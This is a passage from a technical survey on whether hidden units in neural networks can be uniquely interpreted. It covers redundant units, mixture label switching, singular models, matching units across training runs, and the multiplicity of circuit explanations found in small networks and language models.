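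A researcher could use this procedure to make well-defined claims about the units of the canonical form. However, the canonical form is a different network from the stored one. Removing unit 1 takes away 5 tanh(3x + 1) in the stored network above but 2 tanh(3x + 1) in the canonical form.

### Moving a role from one unit to another

The equivalent versions of an irreducible tanh network are isolated points in parameter space, so you cannot move from one to another in small steps without changing the function along the way. Farrugia-Roberts proves that any two equivalent reducible networks, meaning networks with at least one redundant unit, are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function never changes.

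The basic move hands one unit's role to a blank unit. Here is how it works for the two-unit example with one spare unit.

| Stage | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 1, 2) | (1, −2, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Give unit 3 the incoming weight and bias of unit 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, −2, −1) | (3, 1, 0) |
| Shift the outgoing weight from unit 1 to unit 3 | (3, 1, 0) | (1, −2, −1) | (3, 1, 2) |
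| Set unit 1's incoming weight and bias to zero | (0, 0, 0) | (1, −2, −1) | (3, 1, 2) |

All the changes can be gradual. While unit 3's incoming weight and bias change, its outgoing weight is zero, so the network's output is unaffected. As the outgoing weight then shifts from unit 1 to unit 3, the two units' outgoing weights always add up to 2. Halfway through, each unit contributes half, so neither can be called the unit that computes 2 tanh(3x + 1).

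Three such moves swap units 1 and 2, using unit 3 as temporary storage, and two moves can flip a unit's sign. If the function needs at most half of the available units, seven straight segments are enough to connect any two equivalent networks, because many units can move at once.

In *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) describe similar paths in deeper networks and show what happens without a spare unit. They forced two units of a trained network to become identical while retraining everything else to keep the error as low as possible. In an example with five ReLU units, the error rose as the two units approached each other, and it rose more for some pairs than for others. Once the two had merged, one was spare, and the units in that layer could be renumbered in any other way without raising the error further.

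With redundancy, a role is no longer tied to a single unit, but some claims still hold. Every network that computes the example function contains a unit whose activation changes sign at −1/3, however many spare units the network has. The number of such units and the effect of removing one can differ between networks.

### Mixtures with too many components

An overfitted mixture, one with more components than the true distribution, has much the same freedom. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, treat the two models side by side. Their mixture has two normal components with variance 1, weights v and 1 − v, and means μ₁ and μ₂. If the data really come from a single normal distribution with mean μ₀, three lines in parameter space fit perfectly:

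- μ₁ = μ₂ = μ₀, with any v,
- v = 0 and μ₂ = μ₀, with any μ₁, and
- v = 1 and μ₁ = μ₀, with any μ₂.

On the first line, the true component has split in two, like a pair of identical hidden units. On the other two lines, one component is empty, like a hidden unit with zero outgoing weight.

Redundancy is a bigger problem for claims about hidden units than for claims about mixture components, because outgoing weights can be negative and mixture weights cannot. A component with weight 1 can split into 0.5 and 0.5 or into 0.9 and 0.1, but never into 5 and −4, so two components cannot cancel. If a normal mixture fits the true density exactly and has a component with mean 4 and weight 0.2, the population contains a group with mean 4 and a share of at least 0.2. A large outgoing weight in a tanh network does not support a similar conclusion, because another unit may cancel its effect.

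Rousseau and Mengersen studied what happens to extra components in a Bayesian analysis as the number of observations grows. In their main case, the prior on the weights is a Dirichlet distribution, with density proportional to the product of the terms pⱼ^(αⱼ − 1), where pⱼ is the weight of component j. Smaller values of αⱼ make the prior favour weights near zero. The weights of the extra components shrink towards zero in the posterior if every αⱼ is below d/2, where d is the number of parameters each component has besides its weight. If every αⱼ is above d/2, the extra components merge with others and keep substantial weights.

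A rough calculation explains the threshold. An extra component does no harm if it is nearly empty, with a weight below about n^(−1/2), which has a prior probability of order n^(−α/2). It also does no harm if it nearly copies another component, with each of its d parameters within about n^(−1/4) of the other's, which has a prior probability of order n^(−d/4). The first probability shrinks more slowly if α < d/2.

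For normal components with known variance, d is 1 and the threshold is ½, so a uniform prior on the weights (α = 1) leads to merging. If the variance is also unknown, d is 2 and the uniform prior is exactly at the threshold, where Rousseau and Mengersen suspect that the posterior never stabilises. They recommend small values of α because an empty component is easy to recognise, whereas weight can be split between merged components in many ways. *Repulsive Mixtures* (2012) also links overlapping components to a lack of interpretability, and proposes priors that push components apart.

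More data normally makes the choice of prior matter less, but here the prior still determines which kind of redundancy the analyst sees. The two nearly identical components in the plant-height data may be an example of merging.

### Singular models

Treating all equivalent parameter vectors as one point works less well when some units are redundant. Amari and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit, v tanh(wx). Every parameter vector with v = 0 or w = 0 computes the zero function, so these two lines collapse into one point in the quotient space. That space consists of two smooth pieces that touch at this point, where it has no well-defined dimension or direction.

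Statisticians call such models singular. The Fisher information, which measures how much an observation reveals about the parameters on average, is zero in some directions at the redundant points. Standard results about estimation error assume this never happens, so the best-fitting parameters need not follow a normal distribution even with unlimited data, and common criteria for choosing the number of units or components, such as AIC and BIC, lose their justification.

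According to Amari and colleagues, Sumio Watanabe was the first to study the effect of singularities on Bayesian inference. His theory measures how much of parameter space fits almost as well as the best parameters. Suppose the true function is zero and the model is v tanh(wx). For small w, the model's output is close to vwx, so the squared error is roughly proportional to (vw)². If we draw v and w at random between 0 and 1, the chance that (vw)² is below 0.0001 is about 5.6%. In an ordinary two-parameter model with error v² + w², the chance that the error is below 0.0001 is about 0.008%.

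In general, the fraction of parameter space with an error below ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of parameters. In a singular model λ can be smaller, and the posterior favours regions where λ is small. Amari and colleagues conclude that a smooth prior over the weights strongly favours networks that use fewer hidden units. So redundant networks can dominate a posterior even though they have zero volume, because so many good networks lie close to them.

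### Redundancy in trained networks

One objection is that exact redundancy has probability zero. Randomly initialized units are almost never identical, and two units in a trained network rarely have exactly the same weights. If exact redundancy never occurs, the uniqueness theorem covers every network found in practice.

Farrugia-Roberts replies that training does not pick weights at random, so it may still tend toward a set with no volume, and that networks near a reducible one behave almost as that network does. The earlier example supports the second point if its two units are changed from exact copies to tanh(x) and tanh(1.01x). The network is now irreducible, so its function determines both units. But the outgoing weights (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4) give outputs that differ by at most about 0.02 at any input. Removing the second unit still halves the output in the first network and multiplies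 it by about five in the second. The uniqueness theorem does not cover functions that are only nearly equal.

Training can settle on duplicated units, in some cases with outgoing weights of opposite sign. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) started from a network at a local minimum of the training error, where no small change improves it. They split one of its units in two, with shares λ and 1 − λ of the outgoing weight. Every value of λ gives the same function, and the error has zero slope at each of these points, but only some of them may be stable. Depending on the data, the stable splits are those with λ between 0 and 1, like (0.5, 0.5), those with λ outside that range, like (5, −4), or none at all.

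In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) checked how often training produces hidden units with the same incoming weights. They trained networks without biases, with up to five hidden units, from many random starting points. Between 10% and 30% of the runs ended with at least two such units. When they added biases, almost all of the stable duplicates disappeared, so exact duplication may be uncommon in ordinary networks.

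Martinelli and colleagues also found near-duplicate units in networks with biases, on all the data sets they tried. During training, the incoming weights of two units grew more alike, while their outgoing weights grew without limit in opposite directions. The error falls so slowly in these runs that they appear to have reached an ordinary solution. The effect occurred with several smooth activation functions, in networks with one or more hidden layers. Martinelli and colleagues expect it in large models too, but have not measured how common it is there.

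Such pairs are not really redundant, because together they compute something that one unit cannot. For example,

50 tanh(1.01x) − 50 tanh(0.99x)

is close to x multiplied by the slope of tanh at x. It rises to about 0.45 and then falls back towards zero, which a single tanh unit never does. At x = 1 the pair contributes 0.42, but without the first unit, the second contributes −37.9. A removal experiment would make each unit look enormously important, when the meaningful object is the small difference between them. The uniqueness theorem is no remedy here either, since it would correctly identify two units that are misleading to interpret separately.

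Finite data allow further redundancy. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 128 units to recognise handwritten digits. They looked for changes to one layer's weights and biases that would leave every output on 10,000 training images exactly the same, as long as no unit switched on or off. Late in training, such changes spanned 16–64% of the dimensions of the second and third layers' parameter spaces. A shortage of images can't explain this, because with ten outputs per image, the data impose 100,000 conditions on the second layer's 16,512 parameters.

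Most of the freedom in the second layer comes from units that output zero for many images. Such a unit's incoming weights can change in ways that only affect images on which it stays off. These changes don't alter the unit's activations on the data or the effect of removing it, so this redundancy is milder than the choice between (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4). It mainly weakens claims about new inputs, because equally good weights could make "unit 7 detects X" true on the 10,000 images and false elsewhere.

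Tanh units never switch off completely, so these figures may not apply to them, and Lanzillotta and Hofmann did not test them. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, they found no changes of this kind that left the outputs exactly the same, but they did find a similarly large set that left them almost the same.

### What weight decay selects

Without an added criterion, training does not single out one way of dividing a computation among redundant units. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, every redundant parameter vector lies on a straight line of parameter vectors that compute the same function. Many training methods add such a criterion through weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. A defender of claims about single units could argue that this penalty selects one split and so restores a definite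 answer.

For exact copies of a tanh unit, the argument largely works. If the penalty includes the biases, k copies of a unit with incoming weight b, bias c and total outgoing weight a cost least when they share a equally, and the cost is then

k(b² + c²) + a²/k.

In the tanh(x) example, the weight decay penalty is 43 for the weights (5, −4), 2.5 for (0.5, 0.5), and 2 for a single unit whose partner has all its weights at zero. Weight decay thus rules out the cancelling pair and favours removing the spare unit.

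The penalty is not always lowest with a single unit, though. For 3 tanh(x), it is 10 with one unit, 6.5 with two, 6 with three and 6.25 with four. If enough units are available, the network with the lowest penalty has three equal copies, and removing one of them takes away only a third of the output. A researcher who found this would have learned something true about the trained network, but the number three comes from the penalty, since one unit is enough to compute the function.

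For ReLU units, the weight decay penalty does not determine how a unit's output is divided among its copies. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) consider a unit split into copies, each with a share ρ of the original's squared weights. Every copy has the original's incoming and outgoing weights multiplied by √ρ, so it contributes a share ρ of the original's output. The shares add up to 1, so neither the function nor the penalty depends on their sizes. A unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 2 has a penalty of 8, and so do two copies with shares of 0.5 and 0.5, or of 0.9 and 0.1. Shares cannot be negative, so weight decay still discourages cancellation, but removing the first copy could take away half of the output or nine-tenths of it.

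In a Bayesian network with a normal prior, which corresponds to weight decay, Kobialka and colleagues show that these shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution near the lowest-penalty solutions, with parameters equal to (p + 1)/2 for a network with p inputs. For two copies, every split is equally likely when there is one input. With 99 inputs, each copy's share has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so most splits are nearly equal. Redundancy also makes individual weights less informative. In a simple linear network with M hidden units, the posterior of each weight approaches its prior as M grows, even though the data determine the overall function well.

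The gated units of current language models behave more like tanh units in this respect. Copies of a gated unit can split its value and outgoing weights between them without raising the penalty, as ReLU copies can, but each copy needs its own full set of gate weights, so the penalty is lowest for a single copy.

Training does not necessarily reach the lowest penalty, however, as Laurent and colleagues found with small ReLU networks. Martinelli and colleagues note that a weight penalty stops the outgoing weights of their near-duplicate pairs from growing further, but leaves the network stuck with those pairs. A penalty can thus make extreme cancellation less likely, but does not guarantee that each role belongs to one unit.

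## Whether the same units reappear in separately trained networks

Researchers can test whether the same hidden units reappear by training the same architecture several times and comparing the units. If the trained networks differed only by relabelling, each unit in one would have an exact counterpart in another, and renumbering the units (and flipping some signs in a tanh network) would make the two networks identical. If redundancy or genuine multimodality is common, some units should have no counterpart, however well we align the networks.

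The uniqueness theorems don't predict whether the same units will reappear, because two training runs usually produce different functions with about the same accuracy. Units without counterparts would not contradict the theorems, but they would limit how far findings about one network's units generalize to another.

### Matching units step by step

To match the units of two networks, A and B, a researcher runs both on the same inputs and computes the correlation between each unit's activations in A and each unit's activations in B. Correlation ignores scale, so it doesn't matter that the size of a ReLU unit's activation is arbitrary. If the signs of the units are arbitrary too, as in a tanh layer, the researcher takes absolute values. Suppose that two layers of three tanh units have these correlations:

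| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The simplest procedure, semi-matching, matches each unit in A to the unit in B with which it correlates most strongly. A1 and A2 both match B2, A3 matches B1, and the average absolute correlation is 0.8. This is not a renumbering, because B2 has two matches and B3 has none.

A one-to-one matching uses every unit exactly once, and finding the one with the highest total absolute correlation is called the linear assignment problem. Three units per network allow six matchings. The best pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, for a total of 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.3, and the next best totals 1.6. To align the networks, the researcher renumbers B's units to match and flips the sign of B2. If the researcher had used raw correlations instead of absolute values, the best assignment would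 have paired A1 with B3, at 0.1, and missed its close counterpart B2. Larger layers have far too many assignments to list, but standard algorithms find the best one efficiently.

### Why the best match looks good by chance

The best of many candidates will look like a good match even if no candidate truly matches. Suppose a unit in A is unrelated to all 4,096 units in B, and the researcher uses 100 inputs. Each correlation is random, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, but the largest of the 4,096 absolute values is typically about 0.37. Using more inputs solves this problem, as does choosing the partner on one set of inputs and measuring the correlation on another.

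Neither remedy helps when the two layers share information but not units. Suppose layers A and B each have ten units, and every unit computes a randomly weighted sum of the same two independent signals. Each unit then corresponds to a line through the origin of a plane, and the absolute correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their lines. For any unit in A, the nearest of the ten lines in B is about 8 degrees away on average, which gives a correlation of about 0.99. A typical unit in A therefore has an almost perfect match in B, even though all the weights are random.

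The right baseline is a randomly rotated version of B's layer, which replaces each unit with a random blend of all the units. Rotation keeps the layer's information but destroys anything special about its individual units. In the example, the rotated layer would also give matches of about 0.99, so the original units have no advantage. If the original units did match better than the rotated ones, something about the individual units would have recurred in both networks.

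### Matching and merging image classifiers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained the image classifier AlexNet four times from different random starting weights. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of the first network's units had no correlation above 0.5 with any unit in the second network. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers and was 75% in the fifth. Some units matched almost perfectly across networks, while others seemed to exist in only one.

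Li and colleagues also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. On average, about 4.7 units were enough in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, with little loss of accuracy. So in the early layers, many units without a one-to-one match still correspond to a small group. In the later layers, even sums without the penalty predicted poorly, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand. Because they used a fixed threshold of 0.5 rather than a rotated baseline, we can't tell from the percentages how far the matches exceeded chance.

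A second line of work tests alignment by averaging weights. Averaging two unaligned networks usually produces a much worse network, as it did with rows 1 and 8 of the two-unit example. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the units of most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, can be renumbered so that averaging no longer does this. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed fast methods to look for such a renumbering. One matches activations layer by layer, and another compares the weights directly and needs no data. Finding the best weight matching for all layers at once is intractable in general, because renumbering one layer also reorders the next layer's incoming weights. The weight-matching algorithm therefore solves the assignment problem for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until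 the matching stops changing.

Ainsworth and colleagues measured success by the loss barrier, which is how far the error on the straight line between two networks rises above the average error at the ends. After renumbering, the barrier vanished for simple networks that recognise handwritten digits and for very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, but not for ResNets of the usual width. On ImageNet it fell by 67%. They also constructed good solutions that no renumbering can connect without a barrier, so the result depends on which solutions training finds. They add that a failed search is only weak evidence that no suitable renumbering exists, because a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 renumberings.

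For networks of ordinary width, this suggests that relabelling accounts for only part of the difference between runs. Even a barrier of zero is weak evidence about single units. In the earlier example of two identical tanh units, the outgoing weights (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4) both give tanh(x), and so does their average, (2.75, −1.75). There is therefore no barrier between the two networks, and each unit's activations correlate perfectly with those of a unit in the other network. But removing the second unit halves the first network's output and multiplies the other's by five.

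Merging more than two networks raises a problem that also occurs when relabelling mixture samples, where inconsistent labels distort the average used as the reference. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that Ainsworth and colleagues' method for merging more than two networks aligns each network with the mean of the others, which may itself be a bad network. The paper proposes merging pairs first and then merging the results.

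### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text (tokens are words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. They then subtracted a baseline, the highest correlation with the other model's neurons after a random rotation had mixed them together. They did not need absolute values of the correlations because GPT-2's activation function has no sign-flip symmetry.

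A neuron counted as universal if this excess correlation, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The figure was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model. Universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. One responded almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded in medical texts. Universal neurons tended to have large weights and to be inactive most of the time. A neuron's best match in another model tended to be at a similar depth.

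These percentages depend on the cut-off, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge has no principled basis. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.7 and a baseline of 0.3 would not count as universal, although it has clearly recurred to some extent. Still, close counterparts were rare even though the models shared an architecture and training data, which should favour matching. A description of a randomly chosen neuron in one of these models will therefore probably not fit any single neuron in another.

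*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them were still universal at the next stage examined. Removing them significantly increased the models' error. This is causal evidence, which correlations cannot provide, but it concerns the neurons as a group and doesn't show that two matched neurons have the same effect in their respective models.

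### Measures that ignore permutations or rotations

Many comparisons of networks test whether two layers have the same geometry, without matching individual units. Two layers have the same geometry if inputs with similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other. Procrustes alignment rotates or reflects one layer's activations to bring them as close as possible to the other's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare tables of similarities between inputs. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change Procrustes scores, CKA scores, or RSA scores based on Euclidean distances.

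In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) contrast these measures with stricter ones that ignore only the numbering of the units. Suppose A's two units have uncorrelated activations u and v with equal variance, while B's units compute (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. A measure that ignores rotations gives the layers a perfect similarity score, but each unit in B has an absolute correlation of only 0.71 with each unit in A, so no unit of A reappears in B. A perfect score on such a measure is therefore no evidence that individual units recur. A perfect one-to-one match does guarantee a perfect Procrustes score, because renumbering the units is one of the transformations that Procrustes allows. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) scores both kinds of alignment by the average correlation between units after alignment,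 so comparing the two scores shows how much of the similarity depends on blending units.

Low similarity scores can also mislead. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) notes that duplicating some units changes RSA and CKA scores even though the set of distinct units stays the same. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes networks that are equally useful but cannot be aligned by any rotation. In its simplest case, the input is a point on a circle and four ReLU units respond most strongly to the directions 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. A second network uses 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, subtracting opposite units recovers the input exactly in both networks, so with suitable outgoing weights they compute the same function. Yet each unit's correlation with its best match in the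 other network is only about 0.59. The uniqueness theorem rules out such a case for irreducible tanh networks of fixed size.

Semi-matching favours wide layers because they offer more candidate matches. Khosla and Williams give an example in which two unrelated layers of three units both match a layer of six perfectly. Their alternative, soft matching, can split a unit's weight among several partners but gives every unit in a layer the same total weight. In their example, it scores each small layer as only 50% similar to the large one.

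### Are single-unit axes shared?

A unit corresponds to one coordinate axis of its layer's activation space. Khosla and Williams tested whether such axes recur by gradually rotating one network's activations and measuring the soft-matching score. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would not change the score. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR data, the score was highest for the original units and fell steadily with rotation. This held in early and late layers, for different random seeds, two architectures and two versions of the data set.

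This positive result is compatible with the finding in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) that networks "do not converge to a unique basis", as quoted by Gurnee and colleagues. Units can match better than chance without matching exactly. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the positive result to networks with different learning objectives and to brain recordings.

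The effect is much weaker in language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia-160M with other models on 627 sentences. They matched axes between models on some sentences and scored the matches on others. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better in all 12 comparisons, but even a second Pythia-160M trained with a different seed reached only 0.30. The best rotation they found did far better than the original axes, which suggests that the models share much that doesn't line up with individual axes. In a related test against linguistic features, a single rotation worked about as well for 16 tasks as separate rotations did.

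These axes belong to the residual stream, the running total to which each block of a language model adds its output. No activation function acts on them separately, so they are not hidden units in the sense used so far. de Varda and colleagues found that the original axes had almost no advantage before training and a growing one as training went on. One explanation they consider is Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's update separately. Renumbering the axes or flipping their signs does not change how Adam behaves, but rotating them does, so training with Adam can favour some directions without favouring any particular axis number.

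Yamins and Nayebi prove that a weaker kind of similarity can imply that hidden units match. A ReLU unit creates a kink, an abrupt change of slope, where its input crosses zero. Suppose a linear map, possibly with an added constant, turns the inputs of A's ReLU layer into those of B's, and another such map does the same for the next layer. If these maps lose no information, they cannot create or remove kinks, so A's kinks must coincide with B's. Every unit whose kink affects the next layer then has a counterpart, up to scale. This conclusion doesn't cover opposite pairs like those in the circle example, because their kinks cancel. The theorem also doesn't determine how many copies of a unit each network has.

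According to a further theorem, if networks have no redundant units, similarity in the final layer generally forces similarity in the earlier ones. In the residual stream, this holds only for the weaker, linear kind of similarity, so individual axes need not match. Both theorems assume idealised conditions. Approximate versions exist, but whether trained networks are free enough of redundancy is an open question. The scarcity of universal neurons in GPT-2 suggests that real language models do not closely meet these conditions.

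### What an unmatched unit means

A unit may lack a counterpart because it is redundant and the other network does the same job with fewer units. Li and colleagues suggest, for example, that one network might use six filters for faces where another uses five, so a one-to-one matching would pair the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one. A unit may also lack a counterpart because the other network represents the same information in different directions. This could happen through superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Two networks could then learn the same features but distribute them differently among their units. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) examines this possibility.

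*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains why an activation function makes features more likely to line up with individual units but doesn't guarantee that they will. One network may also represent information that a separately trained network doesn't represent at all. This is the clearest form of genuine multimodality, comparable to the three different curves that Wiese and colleagues found in a small tanh network.

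Correlations between pairs of units cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment on several training runs could:

1. Match the units on held-out inputs, searching all layers, and set aside those that clearly beat a rotated baseline.
2. Remove each remaining unit from its own network and refit the outgoing weights of the other units in its layer. If the output hardly changes, the unit was redundant.
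3. Try to predict each of the other units from a weighted sum of the second network's units, again on held-out inputs. A good prediction suggests that the second network has the same information in different directions.
4. Put the predicted activation in place of the real one and check that the first network still works. This matters most for near-duplicate units with large, opposite outgoing weights, where a tiny error in one activation can ruin the output.
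5. If no weighted sum passes these tests in any layer, genuine multimodality is the most likely explanation.

A tanh network with known units would make a good control. The researcher could train new networks on the outputs of a ten-unit network. Any ten-unit network that reproduces the function exactly must contain the original units, up to order and sign. Unmatched units in a new ten-unit network would therefore mean that training had ended in a different, imperfect solution. In an accurate twenty-unit network, unmatched units would suggest redundancy.

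Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. Li and colleagues' sparse predictions correspond to the third step, and in AlexNet's first two layers they favour the explanation that the networks use different directions. Godfrey and colleagues' experiment with joined image classifiers supports the same explanation, because blending channels removed most of the accuracy loss that remained after renumbering and rescaling. In these networks, at least, much of what relabelling fails to match seems to be the same information arranged differently.

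*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* describes a more direct intervention, which trains image classifiers to be as aligned or as misaligned as possible with a reference network's axes. If the misaligned networks performed just as well, the task would not require those units, and any recurrence in ordinary training would have to come from the architecture or the training method.

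## Whether a fixed network has a unique explanation

Even when a network's weights and the order and signs of its units are all fixed, it may be impossible to settle what the units do. A researcher can run the network on any input and change any activation, and the results may still support several explanations.

Here one parameter vector has many explanations that all pass the same tests, whereas in label switching many parameter vectors give the same function. Renumbering the units changes the labels in each explanation but not the number of competing explanations. If unit 3 becomes unit 5, for example, "units 1 and 3 produce the behavior" becomes "units 1 and 5 produce the behavior". The uniqueness theorems for tanh networks don't resolve the ambiguity either, because they concern whether the function determines the weights. The researcher already has the weights and wants a short, correct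 description of what they do.

### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics and called an explanation identifiable if it was the only one that passed a fixed set of tests. Their networks computed Boolean functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation consisted of an algorithm built from logic gates and a map of where each gate sits in the network.

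One common research strategy first looks for a circuit and then interprets it. A test of this strategy used an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each. Every possible circuit was checked by deleting all the units and connections outside it, and 85 circuits still computed XOR perfectly. Each remaining unit was then read as a logic gate, using a cut-off to turn its activation into 0 or 1. An interpretation was valid if every gate followed correctly from the gates that fed into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

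The opposite strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units that carry out its steps. The test is an interchange intervention, which copies a unit's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The output should then change as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the same network. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the units.

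In a circuit from another of their XOR networks, the first unit can be read in two ways. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0 and lowest when both are 1, so the gate it seems to compute depends on the cut-off between "off" and "on".

| Inputs | Activation | Cut-off at −0.003 | Cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | Between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
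| 1 and 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | NAND ("not both") | NOR ("neither") |

A second unit in the same layer behaves the same way, with different cut-offs. XOR is true when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, so the circuit needs one gate of each kind. Of the circuit's 24 valid interpretations, 12 make the first unit NAND and the second NOR, and the other 12 do the reverse. Only the researcher's cut-offs differ, and both units keep their weights, numbers and signs, although they appear to have traded places. Méloux and colleagues also ignored interpretations that differ only in which activations are called 0 and which 1, so this counterpart of a sign flip does not inflate their counts.

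The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When each of the two hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm mapping.

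Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. This makes it hard to extrapolate to language models, which are far larger but also perform far more tasks. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209.

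Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. If uniqueness does matter, they argue, current tests are too weak. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter tests that would also require a causal justification for leaving out parts of the network, or combining several kinds of evidence. They acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

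### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied this question in language models. The study started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz instead tested groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, because 12 neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a particular wrong one. The answer flips when the margin falls below zero.

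In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect. Zeroing them also reduced the margin on reworded questions, and by 24% on ten new questions. These results would normally count as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

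Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions, a method called resampling, and the effect vanished. The activations hardly differ between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53, so the neurons act much like a constant added to the next layer. The model relies on that constant, but there is no sign that it contains anything about Paris or any other city. The zeroing experiment was compatible with both accounts of the neurons, and resampling was needed to decide between them.

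The second study used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually changed the answer from the final one to the intermediate one, in this example from Scar to Simba. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

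| Model | Questions where the full group flips the answer | Of these, questions where non-overlapping subsets each flip it | Smallest flipping subset for *The Lion King* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 neurons |

For 17 of the 28 questions, at least two groups of neurons with no neuron in common were each enough to flip the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data and calls the result exploratory.

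Simple arithmetic suggests why confidence should matter. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 and the effects add up. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group contains three separate subsets that are each enough. If the margin is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four. Both cases have 495 smallest flipping subsets, but two of these subsets can be separate only in the first case. The real effects were close enough to additive for this reasoning to apply roughly. Whether a group looks indispensable therefore depends partly on the question as well as on the neurons.

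The study is small, and its counts could be too high or too low. Yavuz searched only within 12 preselected neurons, so other neurons in the model might have the same effect. Yavuz also identified the non-overlapping subsets by their margins, without checking what text the model would produce. In Qwen3-1.7B, the four small subsets that did produce "Simba" all shared the same two neurons. Part of the effect is also just disruption, because activations from an unrelated two-step question typically reduced the margin by 85–92%.

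### Different circuits in one language model

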